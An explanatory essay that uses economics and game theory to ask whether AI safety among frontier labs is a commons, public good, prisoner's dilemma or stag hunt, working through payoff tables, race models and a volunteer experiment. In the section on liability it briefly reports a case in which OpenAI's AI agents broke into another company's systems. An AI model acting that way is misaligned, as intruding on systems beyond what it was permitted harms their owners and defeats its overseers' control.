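# Is AI Safety a Commons, a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt?

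## Deciding what kind of good AI safety is

AI safety is the work of preventing accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it falls to frontier labs, the few competing companies that develop the most capable AI models. Economics and game theory have several names for situations in which competitors all want something that none of them has enough reason to provide. People who argue over AI policy use these names freely and disagree about which one fits AI safety.

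*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, describes the race as a game in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects that description. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also disagree with it, arguing that a race between states to build superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish racer.

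The label matters because each one points to a different remedy. In a prisoner's dilemma, every lab gains by breaking a promise to slow down, so the promise needs penalties behind it. In a stag hunt, a lab wants to keep the promise if it believes the others will, so inspection may be enough. A commons calls for quotas or for rules that the users make themselves. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed. Whether such an agreement can last without a regulator depends on which of these situations the labs are in.

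### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods into four kinds by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others. It is excludable if someone can keep out people who have not paid.

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a sandwich; a cross-border oil reserve | Common-pool resource (commons): a village pasture; ocean fish stocks |
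| **Non-rival** | Club good: a film-streaming subscription; a satellite network | Public good: street lighting; a stable climate |

The international examples in the table come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), the fullest treatment of the question for AI. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) condenses a longer review by de Neufville and Seth Baum. It applies the same two tests to AI and adds a third, whether the outcome depends on one actor's effort or requires many to contribute. On this account, interests are easiest to align when a good is excludable and non-rival, because the supplier can charge for it and the supply does not run out.

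The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the commons its bad name in a 1968 essay, which imagined a pasture open to every herder. Suppose there are ten herders, and an extra cow is worth 10 to its owner but eats and tramples grass worth 20. The owner bears a tenth of the damage, 2, and so gains 8 overall. Every herder has the same incentive to add a cow, but once all ten have done so, each has gained 10 and lost 20. Hardin thought that only private ownership or enforced limits could prevent the pasture's ruin.

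The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied real pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals, and reported in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that users often manage them without a private owner or an outside authority. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule of 1517 forbade citizens to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and the local official who caught an offender kept half the fine. Ostrom also recorded failures. Unlike the herders in Hardin's account, the ones she studied talked to each other and wrote down their rules.

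"Commons" has since also come to mean a way of governing. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues that theorists of AI governance think almost entirely in terms of the market or the state and neglect communities that manage shared data, models and computing power themselves. An owner can keep others from using any of these resources, so communities that share them do so by choice, whereas Hardin's herders share a pasture because nobody can fence it.

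### Several goods under one name

The phrase "AI safety" covers several things, and they belong in different cells of the table.

Published safety research is a public good. A paper on how to detect deception in a model remains just as useful however many people read it, and its authors cannot keep it from a rival lab. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that the inputs to this research, such as computing power, money and skilled people, are rival and excludable, so labs compete for the resources that produce the shared knowledge.

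Labs may not publish all of this research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda from an international meeting of scientists, likens labs to Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information while competing for orders. The comparison covers only "certain" safety advances, those that bring little competitive edge, which is a serious restriction. Blomquist and colleagues list safety work that a lab can clearly separate from making its models more capable: monitoring tools, testing protocols, plans for responding to incidents, and shutdown mechanisms. They also list work that tends to make models both safer and more capable, including much technical alignment research (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend) and methods for overseeing systems at scale. A lab has good commercial reasons to keep an alignment method secret if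 the method also improves the product. A secret method is a club good, open to every team in the company and closed to rivals.

Freedom from catastrophe is a pure public good. If no AI system ever causes a global disaster, everyone alive benefits, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's safety doesn't reduce another's. A lab that spends money to lower the risk therefore bears the full cost but gets only its own share of the benefit. It may prefer to free-ride, enjoying the safety that others pay for. For this reason, Blomquist and colleagues expect markets to supply too little safety.

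A product's reliability for its buyer is largely a private good. A bank that buys a customer-service model will pay more for one that keeps account details secret, so labs need no treaty to supply that reliability. A single fix protects every subscriber, which makes reliability somewhat like a club good, but the seller can still charge for it. The bank, though, pays only for protection against harm to itself. If the same model would also help a stranger write malicious software, the bank has little reason to pay for preventing that. Good sales of reliable products are therefore weak evidence that the market is supplying safety in the wider sense.

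The public's trust in the industry is the best candidate for a true common-pool resource. Every company that sells AI relies on people's willingness to use it and lawmakers' willingness to leave it alone, and no company can stop a careless rival from relying on them too. One firm's scandal may use up goodwill that all of them needed. The events of September 2026 fit this picture. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within days, by Smith's account, politicians were calling for federal regulation and Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a ban on superintelligence, measures that would bind the other labs too. The analogy with a pasture is imperfect, because ordinary, careful use of AI may build trust up, whereas grazing always uses up grass. A lab with a strong name of its own may also escape part of the damage.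 Evidence on shared industry reputation is needed to judge how much one firm's scandal harms its rivals.

### The case for a "global public good", and objections to it

In international debate, the most popular label for AI safety is "global public good", meaning a public good whose benefits reach the whole world, rather than commons or private good. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, used the term in a statement issued in Venice in September 2024, and it has spread since. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) cites the Venice statement in an argument about AI systems themselves rather than their safety.

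Different bodies call different things a public good when they discuss AI safety. An Oxford-led team, Blomquist and colleagues, compared several statements. The 2024 Venice text applies the term to safety protocols and verification methods, the Manhattan Declaration of the same year applies it to scientific understanding of AI, and a United Nations advisory body adds institutions and infrastructure. The team proposes separating the core good, which is safe and controllable AI, from the tools for achieving it. A company can own a testing tool and charge for it, but it cannot own the absence of the disaster that the tool helps to avert.

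Most of the objections that the team collects concern the label's political effects. Calling safety everyone's good may make it seem like everyone's job and draw attention away from the few labs and states that create most of the risk. This does not follow logically, since who benefits from a good and who endangers it are separate questions, but negotiators could easily confuse the two. Poorer countries may fear that safety rules agreed by the rich will slow their development, as many did in the climate talks. Some critics dislike the economic vocabulary because it gives the state a role only where markets fail and leaves out rights. Another objection is that a company that must give away its safety advances while bearing their cost may fund fewer of them.

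A more basic difficulty is that safety work can also advance capabilities. Labs and governments will try to withhold results that would also strengthen a competitor. This counts against classifying safety as a public good, at least for research, though freedom from catastrophe remains one.

### Sum of efforts, best effort, weakest link

Public goods also differ in how individual efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the main possibilities in 1983, and Scott Barrett applied them to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Suppose that three labs put 5, 3 and 1 units of effort into safety. If the good depends on the sum of efforts, the world gets 9. If it depends on the best single effort, the world gets 5, and the other two labs' efforts make no difference. If it depends on the weakest link, the world gets 1. If the most careful lab then adds one more unit, the sum rises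 to 10 and the best effort to 6, but the weakest link stays at 1.

Progress in breakthrough research depends mostly on the best single effort. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. Once somebody has a method that works, everyone can adopt it, so it makes sense to concentrate money on the most promising groups and then spread the result. Progress in more routine work, such as agreeing on assessment standards, is closer to the sum of everyone's efforts.

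If any one lab can cause an accident that harms everyone, safety is a weakest-link problem, which means it depends on the least careful lab. With real risks, the other labs' care also matters a little. Suppose three labs have independent 1, 1 and 10 per cent chances of causing a disaster. The chance that none does is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 88 per cent. If one of the careful labs eliminates its risk, the figure rises to 89 per cent. If the careless lab reduces its risk to 1 per cent, the figure rises to 97 per cent. Almost all of the possible gain comes from improving the least careful lab, which is a reason for minimum standards that apply to everyone and a reason to doubt how much one conscientious company can achieve alone. This conclusion assumes that every lab's system can cause the disaster. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* instead assumes that the first superintelligence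 permanently decides the outcome, so only the winner's care matters.

### A commons in name only

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models when researchers would follow voluntary codes of AI ethics, of which one survey had counted 84. Nobody in the model uses up a shared resource, although the title suggests Hardin's pasture.

It contains a threshold game. Each group member starts with an endowment of 1 and chooses whether to follow the code, which costs a fraction of that endowment. If enough members comply, all keep what they have left. If too few do, there is a certain probability that everyone in the group, including those who complied, loses part of the endowment. For example, a group of four might need two compliers, with a cost of 0.1 and an expected loss of 0.5 on failure. A member who expects exactly one other to comply gets 0.9 by complying and 0.5 by refusing.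 If nobody else complies, the member gets 0.4 by complying and 0.5 by refusing, and if two others already do, 0.9 and 1. A member therefore does better by complying only when the group would otherwise fall one short of the threshold.

LaCroix and Mohseni then model behaviour spreading by imitation through a population of 100, in groups of up to 20. At each step, one randomly chosen person compares payoffs with another and copies their strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(5(own payoff − other's payoff))). If the other person's payoff is 0.4 higher, the chance of copying is about 88 per cent. People also occasionally switch strategies at random, which represents error and experiment. Depending on the settings, the population drifts towards universal refusal, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or has two resting points, one where everyone refuses and one where some comply and others refuse. Universal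 compliance is a rare third outcome.

Compliance does better when it is a small burden, when people believe that failure is likely and would do serious harm, and when groups are small. Group size matters because it affects how likely one person's choice is to tip the outcome. A person acting alone decides the outcome, whereas in a very large group one person's choice hardly ever matters, and those who refuse avoid the burden of complying. The paper recommends modest codes, adopted voluntarily by single labs or professional bodies, over one long universal list.

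The results hold across the model's settings, but they describe only a model, and the authors offer them as hypotheses for empirical work. The advice on small groups also assumes that each group suffers only from its own failure. That is reasonable for a laboratory's research norms but wrong for a global catastrophe, where one group's negligence can kill people in another group that complies perfectly. The relevant group for catastrophe is everyone able to cause one. It helps that there are few frontier labs, but splitting them into smaller clubs would not help further.

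In the text, LaCroix and Mohseni describe their subject as a social dilemma, in which each individual does better by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates. "Commons" in the title is a loose name for this, and the word is often used this loosely. This does little harm until someone bases a remedy on it. A quota, for example, limits how much each user takes from a stock, so it doesn't apply to this model, which has no stock.

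### From goods to games

A related mistake is to infer the game from the kind of good. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that competition between the United States and China resembles a stag hunt, and they report that some economists use that name for situations with non-rival but excludable resources, which are club goods by definition. The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. The stag's meat is a rival good, and the situation is a stag hunt because of how the hunters rank the outcomes. Babic and Wong may be right about the United States and China, but the excludability of a resource doesn't establish that a situation is a stag hunt.

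People can make the same mistake about public goods by assuming a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. Taylor notes in *The Possibility of Cooperation* that this assumption is widespread, and questions whether the game represents the parties' actual preferences.

Four payoffs are enough to tell the games apart. Two labs each choose to hold back or to race. A lab gets R (reward) when both hold back, P (punishment) when both race, T (temptation) when it races alone, and S (the sucker's payoff) when it holds back while its rival races.

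Suppose that holding back costs a lab 4 in lost business and lowers the risk of a disaster. The lower risk is a public good that both labs enjoy. Payoffs are relative to the outcome where both labs race, which counts as 0. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell below.

Suppose each lab's restraint is worth 3 to both labs, these benefits add up, and a lab loses 4 by holding back. If both hold back, each gets R = 6 − 4 = 2. If only one holds back, it gets 3 − 4 = −1 and the lab that races gets 3.

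| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The ranking is T, R, P, S from best to worst. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both labs race and get 0, when each could have had 2 if neither had raced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the common reading of this result as a conflict between what is rational for each player and what is rational for the group.

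If safety is instead a weakest-link good, with the cost still at 4 and the full benefit still at 6, restraint brings no benefit unless both labs practise it.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | −4, 0 |
| **A races** | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

Each lab still gets 2 from mutual restraint and 0 from mutual racing. But R now exceeds T, so a lab that expects the other to hold back does best to hold back too. P exceeds S, so it does best to race if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and both labs prefer mutual restraint.

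If efforts add up again but each lab's restraint is worth only 1 to either of them, the common interest vanishes.

| Deadlock | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | −2, −2 | −3, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −3 | 0, 0 |

Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint (P exceeds R), so they have nothing to negotiate about. The rest of the world may have a great deal at stake, but the labs' payoffs don't include its losses.

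Raise the value of each lab's restraint to 5, above its cost, and the problem disappears from the other side.

| Harmony | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In harmony, R exceeds T and S exceeds P, so a lab holds back out of self-interest whatever its rival does. Blomquist and colleagues mention a version of this using the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group", which means actors with enough at stake to supply a public good even if nobody joins them. They suggest that great powers might be in that position. *Explaining cooperation under anarchy* (1985), by the political scientist Kenneth Oye, separates harmony and deadlock from the other games because the idea of cooperation does not apply when nobody needs persuading, as in harmony, or when nobody can gain from being persuaded, as in deadlock.

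The good was non-rival and non-excludable in all four tables, which differed only in its value to the labs relative to the cost and in how the labs' efforts combined. A best-effort good can produce another game, chicken. If one lab's research programme, at a cost of 4, secured the full benefit of 6 for both, each lab would want the other to run it, but would run it itself if the other refused. Knowing that a good is a true commons doesn't settle which game the labs are playing either. Bruns (2018) finds that a prisoner's dilemma, a game of chicken or a stag hunt can each underlie a tragedy of the commons, and that a change in how the players rank the outcomes can turn one game into another.

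## Working out whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

In the four tables above, the value of restraint determined which game it was. For the most advanced AI, that value depends mostly on how likely the technology is to escape control and how bad that would be. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* includes both factors in a small model, in which the race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

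### A model of the race

Two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, or to hold back. If neither builds, each gets 0. Whoever builds first wins the race, but loses control of its system with probability p, in which case both sides lose D. Otherwise the winner gains W and the other side loses W. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

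The table gives the payoffs in general and for a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W).

| Payoff | Formula | p = 5% | p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** (races alone) | (1 − p)W − pD | 0.5W | −0.5W |
| **R** (both hold back) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **P** (both race) | −pD | −0.45W | −1.35W |
| **S** (holds back alone) | −(1 − p)W − pD | −1.4W | −2.2W |

P contains no W because the chances of winning and losing cancel out. For any p between 0 and 1, R is greater than P and P is greater than S. The only open question is whether T is greater than R, meaning that a side would build if it knew the other would not. It would if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, which means that p is below W/(W + D). With D = 9W, this threshold is 10 per cent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. Grace doubts that speed benefits even a selfish racer, which amounts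 to saying that T is negative.

Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in the post, argued that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent. In this model, he is right only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. The post's author thinks it plausible that catastrophe is at least 99 times worse, which would put the crossover at 1 per cent or lower. One reader objects that W could be as large as D, since a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see victory as the difference between dying and living almost forever. The ratio of D to W depends on how the decision-makers value these outcomes, and nobody has measured it. Their estimates of p are also vague. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each given a probability of 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said only that it is "not zero", which is consistent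 with either game.

### How much trust a stag hunt needs

The post concludes that an agreement not to build is feasible above the crossover, because neither side would gain by breaking it. But a side that doubts its rival may still prefer to race. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back yields (1 − q)S on average, and racing yields qT + (1 − q)P. With the formulas above, holding back is better when q exceeds the trust threshold, (1 − p)W/(pD).

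| p | Trust threshold if losing costs W | Trust threshold if losing costs 3W |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% |

When p is at the crossover of 10 per cent, a side holds back only if it is certain that its rival will too. At 15 per cent it needs to be 63 per cent sure, and at 20 per cent, 44 per cent sure. A side that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back will hold back only if p is above about 18 per cent. Between 10 and 18 per cent, then, the labs are in a stag hunt but would probably race unless something gave them confidence in each other.

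In the last column, the loss from defeat is 3W instead of W, perhaps because the winner would dominate the loser for good. The crossover stays at 10 per cent, because a side that races alone cannot lose and so T doesn't change. But holding back alone becomes much worse, and the threshold at p = 15 per cent rises from 63 to 77 per cent. Warnings about how terrible it would be to come second therefore cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, though they do make mutual restraint harder to achieve. If the loss from defeat is only 0.5W, the game is a deadlock when p is below about 2.7 per cent.

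Suppose the labs no longer agree about p, and lab A thinks it is 15 per cent while lab B thinks it is 5 per cent. By its own estimate, B gains by racing whatever A does. A would hold back if B did, but if it knows B's view it expects B to race. It then races too, because that gives it −1.35W, whereas holding back alone gives it −2.2W. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, although each lab, by its own estimate, would be better off if neither raced. Inspection cannot help, since it would only confirm that B is racing. B would hold back only if it had better evidence about the danger or faced a penalty for racing greater than 0.5W.

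The model favours racing by assuming that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, so a second racer adds no danger. In a reply to a reader, the post's author notes that the game can become harmony if the loser's system is dangerous too. If each racer's system independently carries the full 15 per cent risk, mutual racing brings a catastrophe with a probability of about 28 per cent. That costs each side 2.5W, which is worse than the 2.2W that a side loses by holding back alone. Restraint is then the best choice whatever the rival does. With D = 9W, the game is a stag hunt only if each system's risk is between 10 and 11 per cent. Whether the loser's system adds danger is the weakest-link question again, and the answer depends on whether the first superintelligence could stop or disarm the second.

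### Breakout

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case against an agreement in a 2024 essay that *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes at length. He expects any arms-control deal to be unstable because "breakout" is too easy. He argues that a few months' lead could be decisive, so each side will be tempted to break the deal and rush to build superintelligence, and will fear that the other is about to do the same.

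The temptation to break out (T) is a separate claim from the fear that the other side will. If p is 15 per cent, a successful breakout is a bad bet even for the side that gets away with it. The fear depends on the trust threshold, and Aschenbrenner's belief that the loser would be left behind permanently is a reason to think the threshold is high. His argument is stronger if p changes over time. If both sides pause and their safety research lowers p from 15 to 8 per cent, T rises from −0.5W to 0.2W, so the success of the pause turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But if the two sides expect the pause to lead to a safe system that they build together, worth 0.5W to each, then R is 0.5W, the crossover falls to 5 per cent, and breaking out at 8 per cent is still worse than keeping to the pause.

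### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Despite its title, the RAND report also finds that the race can be either game. Abraham and colleagues model two countries, with the United States and China in mind, that are each developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking at most tasks. Each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability x, below one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both lose c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from accelerating, is greater than c. If c is greater, the game is a stag hunt, which the report calls a coordination game.

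Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that speed is worth 2. With a shared cost of 1, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 7, 6, 5 and 3, which make a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of 3, they are 5, 6, 3 and 1, which make a stag hunt. The trust threshold is the gain from speed divided by the shared cost, so in the stag hunt it is two thirds. The previous model's formula has the same form, with (1 − p)W as the gain and pD as the cost. The mathematics of the two works is therefore nearly the same, despite their conflicting titles.

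They differ in what restraint means. In RAND's model, someone always develops AGI and restraint only makes it safer, which is closer to pacing than to a halt. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards and that a second accelerating country doesn't increase the danger, and they list both as limitations. Their players are countries that direct their companies, so the result applies to labs only if labs have similar payoffs.

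The report also models the race over many rounds, with income from partial progress. Suppose both countries keep to the baseline until either one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Restraint can then last even when the final prize alone would make the game a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, steady progress together yields more than racing together, and each country can detect the other's acceleration. As AGI comes closer, a country that accelerates has less future income to lose, so this kind of cooperation is weakest just when Aschenbrenner expects breakout.

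A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the same two countries. It finds that they end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth.

### Does a shared catastrophe cancel out?

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a bigger catastrophe would not restrain anyone. In this model, a race is under way and each player chooses whether to deploy first or follow. In the notation used above, with I for the cost of deploying, the leader gets (1 − p)W − pD − I and the follower, who wins nothing, gets −pD. Both payoffs include −pD, so leading is better whenever (1 − p)W is greater than I, however large D is.

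With p at 15 per cent, D = 9W and a deployment cost of 0.1W, the leader expects −0.6W and the follower −1.35W. Each would rather lead than follow, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region" and shows that it widens as D grows. A larger D raises the prize needed to justify deployment but doesn't change the prize that triggers it, so a worse catastrophe doesn't make anyone deploy sooner.

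The algebra is right, and the same cancellation takes place in the stag hunt. P and S both contain −pD, so a side that expects its rival to race should race too, whatever the size of D. But D does not cancel when a side compares racing alone with mutual restraint, because the catastrophe can then happen only if that side races. Tan's comparison leaves out the outcome in which neither deploys. Tan acknowledges that the players in RAND's model can still choose whether to race, whereas Tan's own argument takes the opponent's acceleration as the default. The dispute is therefore about whether the rival's deployment is already certain, which algebra cannot settle. The effect of an accident also depends on the answer. Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race. In the stag hunt model, a disaster that raised both sides' estimates of p from 5 to 15 per cent would change the game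 the two sides are playing.

Tan's own discussion of verification supports this reading. If monitoring proves that a rival cannot deploy for a long time, the leader can stop worrying about being overtaken and weigh the risk on its merits. But Tan expects a sprint once one side learns that the other is close to deploying.

The paper also describes a "saviour premium", the extra reason to lead that a player has if it thinks its system is safer than its rival's. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. Suppose that each of two labs puts its own risk at 15 per cent and the other's at 25 per cent, so at least one must be wrong about which is safer. The crossover does not move, but the trust threshold rises from 63 to 71 per cent because each lab has an additional reason to fear the other's victory.

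### When one side is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), is the earliest formal model of such a race. In it, teams trade safety for speed, and knowing more about rivals' progress can make disaster more likely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), builds on this model and on the work of Katzke and Futerman. It summarises Katzke and Futerman as arguing that the race is a trust dilemma because racing raises the risk of both great-power war and loss of control, so restraint is the only sound strategy for a rational state.

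Roussel and colleagues add a front-runner and a laggard. Each state either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races, which brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, though the surveys would support other figures too. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs both sides C. The model has four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, catastrophe is so costly that both states pause.
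- In Preemption, both race. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here, but so do other games.
- Trust is the stag hunt.
- In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races.

Under their formulas, a lead can move two states from one world to another. In a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, where a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2), two level states are in Trust, which at parity covers values of C from about 1.6 to 8.9. Suppose one state then pulls ahead until it would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. If the front-runner pauses, the laggard's chance of winning is 12 per cent if it also pauses and 38 per cent if it races, a large enough gain to justify the risk. The front-runner still does better to pause, because its lead is large and racing would endanger its own victory. For the laggard to pause as well, C would have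 to rise to about 3.6.

No amount of trust helps in Subversion, because the front-runner would be right to expect the laggard to race. The argument that the front-runner has the most room to slow down is correct in this world but incomplete, because the danger comes from the laggard. A pause is easier to sustain when the prize for winning is smaller and, in most cases, when there is more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

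Roussel and colleagues conclude that a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume, because governments increasingly perceive the risk. Their evidence is open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes. These show that concern has spread, but not that any government considers a catastrophe twice as bad as a victory is good, or that it puts the ratio at any other figure. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

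### An experiment with paid volunteers

All these models assume players who calculate. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them as rival companies and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. After the fifth, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out their earnings. The risk of a setback grew with the share of unsafe moves, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

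A single round is a deadlock. Two safe players get 1 point each, and two unsafe players get 2 each. In a mixed pair, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe one gets 0.6. The setback changes this over the whole race. The table gives the expected totals if each player must be always safe or always unsafe.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock |
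| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt |

In the main analysis, which covers 338 participants from the second round on, the 60 per cent and 90 per cent groups both chose the unsafe option about 56 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent group should have found safety far easier, because its trust threshold is only 3 per cent, compared with 68 per cent in the 60 per cent group. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the predictions that people would choose the safe option more often when the risk was higher, and that a person's general appetite for risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. The 10 per cent group, which they added later, chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time.

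Part of the explanation may be that the real game offered more than two strategies. A player who makes one unsafe move against an always-safe opponent and then plays safe wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that player gets the whole prize instead of half, with a 10 per cent chance of a setback. Once such strategies are available, always playing safe is no longer an equilibrium in any of the groups.

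The positive findings come from exploratory analysis. In one regression, players had more than twice the odds of choosing unsafely after their opponent had done so. The effect is much smaller and narrowly misses statistical significance in a supplementary model that allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker still. Among players whose last moves were both safe, those who were behind tended to play less safely, but the effect was significant in only one of the two full regressions.

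The volunteers could earn a bonus of at most £5, could not talk to their opponents and had no reputation to protect. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment did not test the effect of a shared catastrophe, which is the feature that divides Tan from the stag hunt models. The results also cannot be used to estimate how often a company would cut corners. They can show that people with no special taste for risk still take considerable risks in a race, and that raising the personal stakes from high to very high may not stop them. A wary player in a stag hunt would copy a rival's last move, but Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people also do this in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so the same behaviour by an AI lab would not reveal which game the lab was playing.

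## Checking how much of the harm labs already pay for

Drug makers have as much reason to hurry as AI labs do. The first company to sell a new kind of medicine can take most of the market, and testing delays its income. Yet drug makers do not generally compete by cutting safety. Doctors avoid medicines with a bad record, injured patients sue, and in most countries a regulator must approve a drug before it is sold, so a company that skimps on testing harms itself. If AI labs face similar pressures, the models in the previous section overstate what a lab gains by racing.

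In the summary of a talk, *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, the philosopher Amanda Askell raises an objection: if competition makes AI developers cut corners, why isn't the same pattern more common in other private markets? Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) answer in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that older industries have internalised more of the cost of their failures, meaning that the companies bear it themselves and so take it into account. They also allow that being first may matter less than people assume, since a follower can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market before entering it.

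People who trust such pressures on AI labs usually focus on one of them. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) relies on the courts. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez 2026) points out that when AI agents broke into another company's systems, California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic relies on recruits and customers who prefer a careful lab. None of the three claims that labs already pay for all the harm they risk.

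### A claim about payoffs

The drug-maker argument is an objection to the numbers in the games, not to their logic. In the running example, with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, a side gains 0.5W by racing alone, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose anyone who races is sure to pay a further cost in fines, damages or lost sales.

| Sure cost of racing | T | R | P | S | Game | Trust threshold |
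|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5W | 0 | −0.45W | −1.4W | Prisoner's dilemma | n/a |
| 0.6W | −0.1W | 0 | −1.05W | −1.4W | Stag hunt | 78% |
| 0.8W | −0.3W | 0 | −1.25W | −1.4W | Stag hunt | 33% |
| 1W | −0.5W | 0 | −1.45W | −1.4W | Harmony | n/a |

The game is still a prisoner's dilemma at a cost of 0.4W. It becomes a stag hunt once the cost passes 0.5W, and above 0.95W restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. Evidence that labs pay something for the harm they cause is therefore not enough to show that the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

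When a lab pays also matters. If it pays only after its own system has caused the catastrophe, a 5 per cent chance of paying has to outweigh a gain of 0.5W, so the payment must exceed 10W. That is more than ten times the value of winning, and the lab would owe it just after failing to win.

Askell and colleagues name five conditions that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to a term in these models. High trust means a high probability that the rival holds back. A large shared gain raises R, limited exposure raises S, a small advantage from defecting lowers T, and a shared loss from mutual defection lowers P. Fines and lost sales lower T and P.

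### Buyers, courts and regulators

Buyers can punish an unsafe product only if they can recognise one. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, whose safety consumers cannot judge, and add that even specialists struggle to explain what a neural network does. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor way to find out when a failure may be irreversible. Labs' own knowledge is also limited, and a lab that wrongly believes its system is safe will spend too little on precautions even if it expects to pay for every accident.

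The victims are also often not the buyers. When a court system buys software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer from its errors. Future generations may be harmed too, and they cannot sue. Some harms are too diffuse for a lawsuit. If AI-generated text makes people trust everything online a little less, nobody can say which lab owes what to whom.

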